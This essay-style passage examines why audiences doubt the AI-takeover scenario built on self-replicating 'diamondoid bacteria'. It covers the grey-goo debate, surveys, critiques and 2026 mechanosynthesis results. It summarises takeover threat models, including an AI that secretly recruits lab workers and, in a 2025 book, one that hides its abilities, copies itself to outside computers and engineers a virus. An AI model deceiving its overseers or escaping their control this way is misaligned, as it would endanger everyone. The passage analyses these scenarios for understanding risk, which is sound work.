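People may also judge a technology by whether they like it. Yudkowsky's chapter describes work by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, who gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were greater also lowered their estimate of the risks, which they had been told nothing about. Yudkowsky saw the same pattern in his own early views. He expected more good from nanotechnology than from biotechnology, and worried less about misused nanotechnology than about an engineered virus. He expected the most good from AI and did not worry about it at all. When he later worked through the problems in detail, the order of his worries reversed. Liking a technology could explain why someone who believes in nanotechnology isn't afraid of it, but disliking it would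 not explain why others refuse to believe in it.

The effect of fiction is harder to assess, because it could make a scenario either more or less believable. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as though they were historical cases, and argued that a film can influence people's estimates even when they know it is invented. If so, the many stories about nanomachines should make them more believable. But he also noticed that people seem to think differently when the subject is human extinction, treating it as a matter of myth and novels and no longer thinking that predictions require expertise. In that case, fiction would lead people to dismiss the scenario. He offered this second idea only as a personal observation, and noted that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks yet existed. Either effect might be stronger for a given listener,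 and the plague has also appeared in films.

Denial explains less of the difference. Sandman believes people sometimes shut out a danger because they can't bear to think about it, as he says many did with nuclear war. But a plague that leaves no survivors should be equally unbearable, so anyone in denial about one story should be in denial about both.

People can use psychology to explain away whichever side they disagree with. A believer can say that skeptics are limited by their experience, and a skeptic can say that believers have fallen for a vivid, over-detailed story from films. Yudkowsky warned at the end of his chapter that every uncomfortable truth will seem to fit the pattern of at least one psychological error. He advised dealing with an opponent's factual mistakes first: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" Anyone who wants to know the annual probability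 of an asteroid strike, for example, has to study astronomy, even if a critic calls a novel about such a strike immature or apocalyptic.

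## Self-replicating nanomachines in public debate, from grey goo to diamondoid bacteria

People argued about self-replicating nanomachines for years before the machines became a standard example in warnings about AI. The danger they discussed was mostly an accident, and it did not depend on a superintelligence. Unlike the experiments on familiarity, this earlier debate shows how people reacted to this particular idea. Many took it seriously, and some of the firmest dismissals came from scientists.

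### Grey goo

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, brought molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines by placing atoms or molecules in exact positions, to a wide audience in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagined microscopic robots called assemblers that could make almost anything this way, including more assemblers. He warned that artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones and able to eat nearly anything, could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Such a runaway population of machines is known as grey goo.

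The fear reached the general public much later. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy grouped nanomachines with engineered organisms and intelligent robots because all of them could copy themselves. He argued that a bomb goes off only once, while one robot can become many, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. Two years later, in Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, a swarm of microscopic machines escapes from a laboratory in the Nevada desert, reproduces, learns and hunts people. *It's a Smaller World*, a Project Syndicate essay from the period, names Prince Charles among the worried and mentions calls to ban further research on nanotechnology.

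The best-known opponent of the idea was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of open letters between him and Drexler in December 2003. Smalley argued that the chemistry could not work. He also described reading thirty of the best essays from a competition for Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the children who wrote those were deeply worried. Smalley accused Drexler of frightening them and promised that there would be "no such monster as the self-replicating mechanical nanobot of your dreams". *Grey goo is unlikely* mentions a complaint from Drexler's side that Smalley had made up an unworkable design and then argued against it.

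Thirty essays by pupils keen enough to enter a nanotechnology competition are a small and unrepresentative sample, but these pupils had the opposite reaction to leplen's. They heard about the machines from people who presented them as a technology that was on its way, and many believed it.

Official opinion favoured Smalley's view. In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology for the British government. It dealt mainly with the possible toxicity of very small manufactured particles. The academies had found no evidence in the scientific literature that anyone could make self-replicating robots, and no mainstream interest in trying, so they discussed them only in an annex. That same month Charles wrote in *The Independent on Sunday* that he had never used the expression "grey goo", and that belief in planet-eating robots belonged in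 science fiction.

Drexler was retreating from grey goo too, though for a different reason. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need machines that survive and replicate in the open. A factory fixed in place could make the parts for another factory, taking its instructions from a computer and its raw materials from a supply line. Like a printer, it could not run wild. Someone who wanted to make grey goo would have to add the ability to move around, find raw materials and carry a full set of instructions. This would not happen by accident, because it would be difficult and would serve no manufacturing purpose. Phoenix and Drexler worried more about people using such factories to make weapons.

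Someone who vaguely remembers that scientists dismissed grey goo may dismiss the AI scenario too, but most of the reasons for dismissing grey goo do not apply when an AI is the builder. In 2004 it made sense to point out that nobody was trying to build such machines and that a manufacturer would have no reason to, but a hostile superintelligence would have a reason and would try. Only Smalley's objection, that the chemistry cannot work, applies equally to both scenarios, because it does not depend on who is building the machines.

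### Surveys of an unfamiliar technology

Most of the public had no opinion on grey goo because they had barely heard of nanotechnology. In a survey of about 1,000 people in Britain for the Royal Society's report, 29% had heard of nanotechnology and 19% could attempt a definition.

In 2004, Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie, then at North Carolina State University, surveyed 1,536 adults in the first national telephone survey on nanotechnology in the United States. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about it, yet 40% expected more benefits than risks and only 22% expected more risks than benefits. Cobb and Macoubrie then listed several risks and asked which was the most important to avoid. About a third chose the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices. Others chose an arms race, or breathing in particles that build up in the body. Roughly one in eight chose the uncontrollable spread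 of self-replicating robots.

The question doesn't show whether the other seven-eighths found the robots absurd. A person might think runaway robots possible but worry more about surveillance because it seemed more likely and closer at hand. The answers combine how probable people think a danger is with how bad they think it would be, and the two can't be separated. The interviewers also read the robots out as one of nanotechnology's potential risks, which probably made them sound more credible than they would have in conversation. Even so, some respondents ranked the robots above much more ordinary worries.

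Some researchers expected support for nanotechnology to grow as knowledge spread, because polls had found that the few people familiar with it tended to like it. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues later tested this expectation in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). They questioned more than 1,800 Americans, first measuring whether each person preferred hierarchy or equality and whether they put the individual or the community first. One group then gave its opinion of nanotechnology with no further information, while the other first read two short, balanced paragraphs about its possible risks and benefits.

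People with different values gave similar answers when they hadn't read the paragraphs. Among those who had, about 86% of people who favored hierarchy and individualism thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with about 23% of people who favored equality and community. Each group seems to have taken from the same text whatever suited its general attitude to commerce and industry.

Participants' views in Kahan's experiment grew further apart after they read an explanation, which is a problem for the view that people reject strange claims only because nobody has filled in the missing steps. But the explanation was only two paragraphs long, and participants were judging whether a technology was worth having. Nobody asked them whether a self-copying machine was possible, and a person's politics may matter less to that question.

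### The scenario and its missing steps

The best-known AI version appears in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. In this version, the AI gets access to the internet, orders custom biological material from commercial firms, and pays or persuades someone who doesn't know who the customer is to do the remaining laboratory work. This produces a crude first molecule-sized factory, which builds better machinery. That machinery builds "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves using sunlight and the common elements in air, drift around the world, get into people's bodies and strike everyone at the same moment.

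Yudkowsky presented this as a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better that no human has thought of. The story is only a few sentences long, but a listener has to accept quite a lot to believe it, even after granting that the AI exists and is hostile.

| What the listener must accept | How *AGI Ruin* treats it |
|---|---|
| The AI can get strangers to do laboratory work without arousing suspicion | Stated |
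| It can design biological molecules that do what it wants | Stated, with a reply to critics |
| Machinery made from biological parts can build machinery of a quite different kind | Stated, without saying how |
| The new machines can copy themselves outdoors | Stated |
| They can reach everyone before anybody notices or stops them | Stated |
| Development would take the AI a short time, with few failed experiments | Left unsaid |
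| The AI could keep itself running once everybody was dead | Left unsaid |

The reply to critics concerns protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. People used to ask Yudkowsky how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve it, but they mostly stopped after 2020, when the AI system AlphaFold 2 could predict most such shapes well. This is a fair example of an absurd-sounding step becoming ordinary, though predicting the shape of a natural protein is much easier than designing a working factory.

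*AGI Ruin* covers the step from biological to non-biological machinery in half a sentence. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it more fully in the nanotechnology supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Living cells already use proteins to make materials that are not protein, such as bone and wood, so a designer might use proteins to make small tools, and use those to make smaller and stronger ones. An audience that has never heard this explanation is likely to imagine the AI producing diamond robots from a test tube with no intermediate steps.

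A deeper disagreement is about how fast such machines could be developed. Yudkowsky and Soares think the work is mostly thinking, which a superintelligence would do very fast, and that testing would not take long. The strongest reply is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* by titotal (2023), a pseudonymous computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale. An AI can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but a good simulation in quantum chemistry can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and then somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. Since the AI would not yet have nanomachines to do this work, it would have to use human staff, which would limit it to human speed, or get an automated laboratory built first.

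Several of the steps in the table depend on the disputed question of whether thought can replace most experiments. The design, the change of materials and the short schedule are all more likely if it can than if it can't. So it would be a mistake to give each step its own modest probability and multiply them as though they were unrelated.

Audiences are least likely to work out the last step in the table on their own. In *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is short for transformative AI), the research group AI Impacts pointed out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died tomorrow, an AI in today's data centers would probably not survive either, because people keep its computers running.

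Yudkowsky has explained why an AI would build nanomachines when a disease would do, but the explanation is missing from the famous passage. He gave it in December 2023, in the discussion under *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, a post on LessWrong. In his view, a superintelligence would not kill the people who keep its computers on until it had its own manufacturing. The nanomachines, or algae that the AI had taken over and altered, would provide it by building enough computing hardware to run the AI after humans were gone. They would therefore replace the human economy as well as serve as a weapon. A listener who hears only about the weapon will naturally wonder why the AI goes to so much trouble.

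### Separating the questions

In the comments on titotal's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, split the argument into separate questions and put rough numbers on them. He asked whether a self-copying factory is possible if it has to use diamondoid (in writing on nanotechnology, any stiff material bonded much like diamond), and whether one is possible if it can use any material. He also asked whether a million superintelligences could work out how to build one within a few years. He chose a few years because he thought an AI that needed ten would probably find a better way to take over. He said his number for the last question was more or less made up, and he suspected titotal's numbers were too.

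| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in diamondoid? | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Possible in some material? | 95% | Above 95% |
| Achievable by a million superintelligences in a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |

Kokotajlo and titotal agree less than they appear to in the middle row, because they had different machines in mind. Kokotajlo meant a general-purpose machine dramatically more impressive than ordinary life, while titotal meant anything self-copying that improves on bacteria and viruses, and had no idea how far the improvement could go. But neither thought the idea of self-copying machines was absurd. They disagreed about one material and about how fast the work could go, and titotal also doubted that a million superintelligences would exist and cooperate.

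Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's more sympathetic readers, gave only about a 5% chance that the AI's eventual machines would be made of diamondoid, the material whose name made the scenario famous. Even if diamondoid were the best material in theory, he reasoned, something easier would probably be good enough.

Another commenter, Jessica Wen, had studied materials science and suspected that other stories about AI catastrophe would also fail on engineering grounds when examined. Kokotajlo thought this was the wrong lesson. He argued that Yudkowsky, an amateur, would have guessed wrong about how to build any given future invention, just as people in the nineteenth century could not have described most twentieth-century machines. They could still have predicted heavier-than-air flight. This is a good reason not to treat a faulty design as proof that nothing similar can work, but it doesn't support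 the belief that something similar will, because people in the nineteenth century also expected inventions that never came.

### The phrase "diamondoid bacteria"

Titotal traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a Twitter post of 15 September 2021 and concluded that Yudkowsky had invented it. A Google Scholar search found no academic papers that used it, and an ordinary web search found a handful of uses, all by Yudkowsky or by people quoting him directly or indirectly. Titotal guessed that Yudkowsky meant it as poetic license, to make the machines seem more real.

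"Diamondoid bacteria" sounds like an established technical term. Someone who hears it may assume that nanotechnology specialists use it, look it up, find nothing, and decide that the speaker is making things up. At least one reader went through this. Marcel D, commenting on titotal's post, wrote of having "long loathed" the term after realizing that Yudkowsky had coined it.

Those who looked up "diamondoid bacteria" were partly right. Yudkowsky had made up the name, but most of the ideas behind it were older and came from other people. Drexler described artificial "bacteria" in 1986. In 2000 Robert Freitas, a researcher on molecular nanotechnology, published calculations about microscopic machines that would run on sunlight and air and could consume the living world. Yudkowsky himself had described a similar route to nanotechnology years before he used the phrase. This literature used terms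 like "diamondoid mechanosynthesis" and "ecophagy", so a person who knew only Yudkowsky's phrase could not easily find it.

Checking whether anyone else uses a term is a sensible way to catch a crank, but with "diamondoid bacteria" it misled the more careful listeners about where the ideas came from. Those who never looked up the phrase could go on assuming that it had a body of research behind it.

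The word "diamondoid" was itself disputed. In chemistry it refers to a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, and titotal thought that using it for any stiff material would annoy materials scientists and give critics an easy target. The commenter Andrew Clough replied that English speakers ordinarily add "-oid" to a word to mean something similar, so a bean bag could be a "chairoid". Titotal answered that nobody would mind a new word, but this one had had an accepted scientific meaning since the 1960s. Each is right about some readers, because a layperson will take the word to mean "like diamond" while a chemist will think of the hydrocarbons.

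In November 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that he had mostly switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about the fact that nobody yet knows how to assemble a diamond lattice mechanically. The new phrase is no clearer, since ordinary bacteria are also full of covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. In the same discussion Kokotajlo wrote "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing", which is clumsy but won't be mistaken for an established technical term.

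### Three reactions

People who found the scenario hard to accept drew very different conclusions from it. According to titotal, Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of the movements that worry most about AI extinction, cited "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk and called it "patently ridiculous". leplen had feared this reaction, in which one outlandish example discredits the entire argument. If titotal's summary is fair, Torres's inference is weak, because the risk from AI does not depend on this one route.

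The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that when he first thought about AI risk, he tried to imagine nanobots and was not good at it. He looked at farmland from a bus and wondered whether he was supposed to picture it covered in computers. At the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center in Oxford, he asked someone how to imagine the AI killing everyone, and the person answered "whirling knives". He understood the ideas but wasn't worried in his gut. He gave both the knives and diamondoid bacteria as examples of what he calls the "unreality" of futurism.

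Carlsmith did not treat that feeling as a refutation. His case suggests that how likely a person thinks a scenario is need not match how real it feels to them. Survey researchers would have grouped him with Torres if they had asked only whether the scenario "feels real", but might have placed him nearer Yudkowsky if they had asked for a probability.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave his first thoughts on a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a 2025 blog post of the same name. In 2008 he had considered worries like theirs comically premature. By 2025 he thought that AI systems were already showing some of the behavior Yudkowsky had warned about, such as lying to people in pursuit of a goal, and that governments needed to be much more cautious. But he balked at the part of the book where the AI releases self-replicating nanotechnology that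 covers the planet in hours or days. A large part of him still screamed that "there must be practical bottlenecks" that nobody had fully accounted for.

Aaronson's objection is more specific than "absurd" because it concerns how long things take. It is close to titotal's argument about laboratories, although Aaronson did not say which bottlenecks he had in mind. He limited his objection to timing and accepted much of the rest. A commenter on his blog objected more broadly, complaining that every story of AI apocalypse comes down to "AI is indistinguishable from magic, we die".

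### Yudkowsky's defense of his wording

In the December 2023 discussion, Yudkowsky defended talking about diamond by arguing that the public tends to imagine a kind of cosmic bargain, in which living things can heal and reproduce but have to be soft, while machines are strong but dead. Anyone who thinks this way will find a self-copying machine as hard as diamond absurd before hearing any argument. So he first explains why flesh is weaker than diamond. Proteins fold into shape under weak forces, which he compares to static cling, and a material fails at its weakest points. On this account, a machine could have stronger joints and still move and copy itself without violating any physical law.

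Titotal, whose post started this discussion, objected that proteins are full of strong bonds. Yudkowsky replied that this misses the point, since a frame of steel beams taped together is only as strong as the tape. He did have what he called a moral qualm about bone. Its individual bonds are as strong as those in diamond, and it is weaker mostly because its structure is irregular and full of fault lines, which the static-cling explanation leaves out. Another physicist in the discussion suggested "glue" as a fairer comparison and estimated that the best engineered material would beat tooth, bone or spider silk by less than a factor of ten, far less than the difference between the two kinds of bond would suggest.

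This is a reasonable account of how to reach a beginner, and it follows Yudkowsky's own advice to start from what the audience accepts and add one step at a time. But it defends the comparison with diamond and does little to justify the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", which contains none of the explanation. A listener who hears only the phrase gets the conclusion without the steps, and one who knows some chemistry will stop to argue about the bonds.

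### Why not just say "pandemic"?

One commenter in that discussion asked why Yudkowsky didn't use a more familiar example. The commenter had had some success getting people to take AI seriously by describing an AI that rapidly improves viruses, and thought "ten pandemics a month" would make the point without going far beyond existing biology. Yudkowsky answered that pandemics cannot replace nanotechnology in his argument, because they would kill people without giving the AI the manufacturing it needs. He also worried that audiences would start thinking about film plots in which heroes defeat the disease and hunt down the AI's hidden lair.

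When skeptical listeners insisted on an example, another participant compromised by describing a pandemic in which the AI keeps a small workforce alive to maintain its hardware while it builds something better. Listeners seemed to find this more convincing and "less sci-fi" than nanotechnology. The evidence is anecdotal, since the participant had tried the story on fewer than ten people and had not randomly assigned them to one story or the other. But it is one of the few direct comparisons of the two stories, and the result is what one would expect. The same participant had found it easier to persuade people that a film-like danger could still be real than to persuade them of anything involving Drexler's kind of nanotechnology.

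For Yudkowsky, the two stories differ in more than how familiar the weapon is, because the disease story has an extra problem, which is how the AI survives afterwards. Listeners may find the disease more plausible partly because nobody has pointed this problem out to them.

### Nanotechnology in the 2025 book

When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for a general audience, they built their takeover story without nanomachines. As I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* summarizes the plot, an AI called Sable hides its abilities, copies itself to outside computers and engineers a virus that leaves people dependent on treatments only AI can design. Humanity has to devote more and more computing power to AI to stay alive, and Sable gradually secures its position. This addresses the problem of how the AI survives, because people keep its machines running until it no longer needs their help.

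*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves tiny molecular machines out of its account of how humanity loses, but they appear later, in the ninth chapter, when Sable pushes its technology toward the limits of physics. The list of speculative technologies on the book's website includes both these machines and artificial ribosomes as examples of molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the online supplement that their takeover scenario deliberately assumes no general ability to build things atom by atom, because a superintelligence "doesn't need an utterly overwhelming technological advantage" to win. They say it probably would have such an advantage, and that the most likely outcome, which they left out of the scenario, is that it finds some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology and humanity just loses. They do not say that they were trying to sound less like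 science fiction, though the choice also means readers don't have to accept several of the hardest steps.

Aaronson still objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario. By his own summary, the nanotechnology arrives after the AI has spread across the internet and built robot factories, when humanity is already in desperate trouble. If he is right about the bottlenecks, the last stage would take years instead of days, which would matter mainly if people could still fight back. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it doesn't matter how close the technology gets to the physical limits. A reader who finds the ending implausible can therefore still accept the argument for the takeover, unless the ending has led them to dismiss the rest.

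### Ordinary bacteria as machines

Another way to make the nanomachines less strange is to describe something familiar in the same terms. Project Syndicate's essay opens with an imagined look through a microscope at tiny machines that take apart whatever surrounds them, molecule by molecule, and build exact copies of themselves. After 20 generations, each one has become more than a million. The essay then identifies the machines as bacteria, countless millions of which live in every human gut.

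Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison with algae, but they use it to argue that self-copying machines are possible and that designers might improve on the living ones. The Project Syndicate essay instead uses bacteria to reassure people. It calls grey goo "a purely imaginary danger" and argues that artificial assemblers would face the same limits as bacteria, which cannot travel far unless something carries them and soon run out of raw material.

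After this reframing, nobody can reasonably say that a microscopic machine that copies itself is impossible. The reframing also shows how little the arithmetic of doubling proves. A bacterium that divided every 20 minutes and never ran short of food would have descendants outweighing the Earth in less than two days, but in billions of years bacteria have always run out of something first. The machines in *AGI Ruin* are supposed to avoid the shortage by feeding on sunlight and air, but algae, which also live on those, still need minerals such as iron that the air barely supplies.

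## Whether self-replicating nanomachines could be built

Arguments about whether anyone could build self-replicating nanomachines tend to mix four questions: whether physics allows such a machine, whether engineers could get there from the tools they have now, how long it would take, and whether the machine would outcompete living things outdoors. The answers can differ a great deal. Kokotajlo and titotal, for example, agreed that some such machine is possible but disagreed about how soon anyone could build one. A listener who calls the AI scenario absurd may doubt that the machine is possible, or only that it could be built so soon.

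### What living cells prove

Living cells show that tiny machines can move, build and reproduce, which answers the broadest version of the physics question. The protein ATP synthase turns like a water wheel as charged particles flow through it. Another protein, kinesin, carries cargo along fibers inside nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second. Algae copy themselves using sunlight.

It is harder to show that a designer could do much better than life. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection is a slow and limited way of finding designs. A mutation that raises an organism's reproductive success by 3%, which is a lot, has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population. If it does spread, it takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000. Features that need several changes at once are much less likely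 to evolve. If a useful structure requires five genes, and 10% of the population carries each, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five. So evolution rarely produces anything that is useless until it is complete. They count only three cases in which life evolved a freely rotating wheel, all of them molecular, though wheels are easy for engineers to make.

Their other argument is that proteins hold their shape only weakly, which Yudkowsky also argued when defending his talk of diamond. They add that life uses such proteins because a random change to one often produces a slightly different protein that still works. This helps evolution, but an engineer doesn't need it.

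In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis, Drexler tried to calculate what stronger machines could do. The book assumes mechanosynthesis, the making of chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules. Its designs include a gear of about 3,500 atoms and a factory that produces its own weight in goods in about an hour. In 1998 Robert Freitas used similar methods to design an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure tank of diamond or sapphire-like material that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a real cell of the same volume. These calculations may show that a finished device would work, but they don't show how to make one.

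In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) checked many of the main claims in Drexler's book and concluded that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, though the machines might be slower and weaker than Drexler expected. He thought a million operations per second was reasonable for a single device, since the probes of some microscopes already vibrate hundreds of times faster. He was more doubtful about factories that double in hours. Researchers have found more sources of friction in nanoscale machinery than Drexler allowed for, and small losses in every motor and bearing add up.

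Rintamaki also doubted that ribosomes prove much about Drexler's machines. A ribosome is soft and works in water, where molecules reach it by random collisions. Drexler's machines would be stiff, work in a vacuum and move every part along a fixed path. This is a good objection, because although cells prove that self-copying machinery is possible, they are weak evidence that it could be built from such different materials and work in such different surroundings.

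There are also chemical reasons to doubt that such machines could be built. Surfaces cling to each other strongly at this scale, so the parts of a dry machine would tend to clump. Water would free the parts, but it would ruin the highly reactive fragments used to make diamond. A vacuum would protect the fragments, but some gas would leak in whenever the machine took in raw material. The machine must also pick the right molecules out of its surroundings. Cells do this with flexible enzymes, which shake too much at room temperature to place atoms exactly. Nobody knows how to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperatures, so a machine with a diamond shell might have trouble opening it to reproduce. Solving these problems by adding water, enzymes and soft parts would produce something close to a cell.

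Defenders can reply that each objection assumes most of the design and then finds a problem with the rest. A machine might bring in power as electricity or motion, which can cross a sealed wall more easily than fuel molecules can. It might use a wet, cell-like part for feeding and a dry compartment for precise construction. Nobody has shown that a complete machine of this kind would work or that it would break a physical law. The broad idea of an improved self-copying machine is therefore well supported, but whether the tough, diamond-like version in Yudkowsky's story could be built is still an open question.

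### Placing the first carbon atoms

Smalley argued that the chemistry could not work for two reasons, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. He thought a reaction would require controlling about ten atoms at once, and that there wasn't room for so many manipulators. He also thought atoms would stick to the manipulator and not come off. Drexler answered that controlling fewer atoms would be enough, and pointed to experiments in which researchers had already moved single atoms with microscopes.

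The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, began working on the problem in the early 2000s. It planned to make small diamond structures by mechanosynthesis, then more complex ones, then many at once, and finally a factory that could copy itself. The first three stages were due by 2023 and commercial factories by 2030. As titotal found, nearly everyone involved worked on theory.

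One of their papers simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Titotal compared the task to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand away. The simulated carbon pair bonded readily to the diamond, but when the tool pulled back, removing the pair took less energy than leaving it behind. With germanium atoms in the tip, placement failed four times out of five, and with silicon atoms it failed every time. The simulations also suggested that two such tools would fuse if their tips met.

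A later paper used a more elaborate simulation and found that the germanium tip worked every time, whereas an earlier simulation had given a success rate of 20%. Titotal found the new result surprising but didn't feel qualified to reject it. Only an experiment could show which simulation was more accurate.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, tried to do the experiments. He had criticized Drexler's ideas in a 2004 debate but thought they deserved a test, and his project began in 2008. After ten months his team had only a few blurry images of the diamond surface and switched to silicon. The main problem with diamond was the microscope's tip. A researcher can restore a damaged tip by pressing it into a silicon surface, but diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. Silicon surfaces are also much easier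 to clean and flatten. On silicon, the team flipped atoms back and forth mechanically but did not place any carbon.

In 2023, titotal wrote, correctly at the time, that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had turned out to be too hard. It has since been done. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports doing it on silicon at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors.

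The team reversed the usual microscope arrangement, in which a sharp tip moves over a flat surface. Here the moving part is a flat silicon chip, and the tips are tall molecules standing on the surface below. Each molecule is a small carbon cage on three legs, with a germanium atom at the top that holds a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap. The team first strips hydrogen from two spots on the chip to make them reactive. A voltage then removes the iodine cap, and the chip moves toward the molecule in steps of 50 trillionths of a meter until the carbon pair bonds to the silicon. When the chip pulls back, the bond to the germanium breaks and the carbon pair stays on the chip.

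This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team arranged nine pairs in an X and added second pairs on top of earlier ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. It also built two such chains side by side. The four steps succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time, so all four would succeed in about 70% of runs.

The achievement answers the simplest form of the sticky-fingers objection, but it is far short of what a factory would need. The work was done one operation at a time, in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. At a 93% success rate, a run of a hundred placements would finish without a failure about once in a thousand tries. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions a design for a robot arm with only 2,596 atoms. Building it two atoms at a time, with an even chance of making no mistakes, would require a failure rate of no more than about one in 1,900 placements.

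Speed is another problem. A diamond cube a thousandth of a millimeter across, about the size of a bacterium, contains roughly 180 billion atoms. One tool placing two atoms every second would need about 2,800 years to build it. This is why the Nanofactory Collaboration wanted many tools working in parallel, and why a machine that builds copies of itself would be so valuable.

Rintamaki proposed five milestones: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. The Ottawa results are well past the first milestone and are a start on the second. Nobody has used mechanosynthesis to build a motor.

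### Forecasts at human speed

Titotal guessed that at the 2023 pace of research, molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years, if it arrived at all. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. The 2026 results are a reason to shorten titotal's estimate somewhat, but not to a few years. Titotal had described the field as fairly dead, yet within three years researchers were placing carbon atoms reliably. The later steps, however, are much harder than placing atoms.

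Enthusiasts have a poor record of predicting when self-replicating nanomachines will arrive. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that the technology would arrive no later than 2010. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recalled that Drexler was one of seven futurists who made 30-year predictions in 1995, and that he expected complete assemblers, revived cryonics patients and a large part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026. These failures are a good reason to distrust enthusiasts' timetables, but they are much weaker evidence that the machines are impossible, since people also predicted flying machines too early.

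Ben Snodin, who studied nanotechnology as a possible area for policy work, was more cautious. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, he put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 at 1–2% without transformative AI, and thought there would probably be a long period of development with clear warning signs. In Yudkowsky's scenario, however, a superintelligence develops the technology, so someone could reasonably accept Snodin's estimate and still worry about what a superintelligence would do.

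In 1981, Drexler proposed that engineers could reach molecular machinery by learning to design proteins, which turned out to be very difficult. In his 2024 essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argued that AlphaFold and newer AI systems that design proteins have removed this obstacle. But he wrote that the chain of required developments "remains long", because several more generations of materials and devices must follow the proteins.

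Drexler, the person most associated with nanotechnology, was more specific in *MSEP*, a June 2025 essay that introduced free software for designing molecular machines. He thinks the path from present protein engineering to a self-assembled molecular 3D printer is clear in outline. Many paths lead on from there, but nobody has described any in detail. Chemists still can't make the dense, diamond-like parts that the software displays. Drexler calls design the central challenge at every stage and expects advanced AI to meet it eventually. His view is more modest than either the swarm story or its dismissal.

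### How much laboratory work thinking can replace

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. How much this would help it build self-replicating nanomachines depends on how much of the work is thinking. If the project would take human researchers 60 years, and the AI sped up all the thinking but none of the laboratory work, it would still need as many years as the researchers would spend on laboratory work.

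| Share of the 60 years spent on laboratory work | Time the AI would need |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 years |
| 10% | 6 years |
| 5% | 3 years |
| 1% | About 7 months |

Beyond a certain point, thinking faster saves little time. Under the assumptions in the second row, an AI that thought a million times faster would still need about six years. To finish sooner, it would have to run fewer experiments, run them faster or run more of them at once. The 60 years are partly due to how few people work on the problem, so a large, well-funded human program would be quicker too.

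Most of the exchange between Kokotajlo and titotal was about these possibilities. Kokotajlo began by arguing that if a self-copying factory is possible at all, a galaxy full of superintelligences could surely build one in a million years, and titotal agreed. The question was then how much less would be enough. Kokotajlo divided the inputs into ideas, experiments and computing power, and argued that nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude how much of each the job requires. Because a million superintelligences could supply many orders of magnitude more than humanity has so far, he thought there was a fair chance that they would supply enough. He based his 50% estimate for some powerful nanofactory on this argument, compared with 5% for a diamondoid one.

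Titotal still expected that depending on human staff, or on an automated laboratory that people would have to build, would slow the AI down too much. Kokotajlo replied that people following a superintelligence's instructions would be much quicker than people working out what to do themselves, and that the laboratory might take a year or two. He was assuming an obedient nation working in the open, and he agreed that secrecy would make the job significantly harder. Titotal asked whether someone in that nation would warn the rest of the world, and they didn't resolve the question.

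So Kokotajlo's 50% applies to an AI that already controls a great deal, not to the version in *AGI Ruin*, where the AI works in secret. A reader can consistently find the secret version incredible and the open version plausible.

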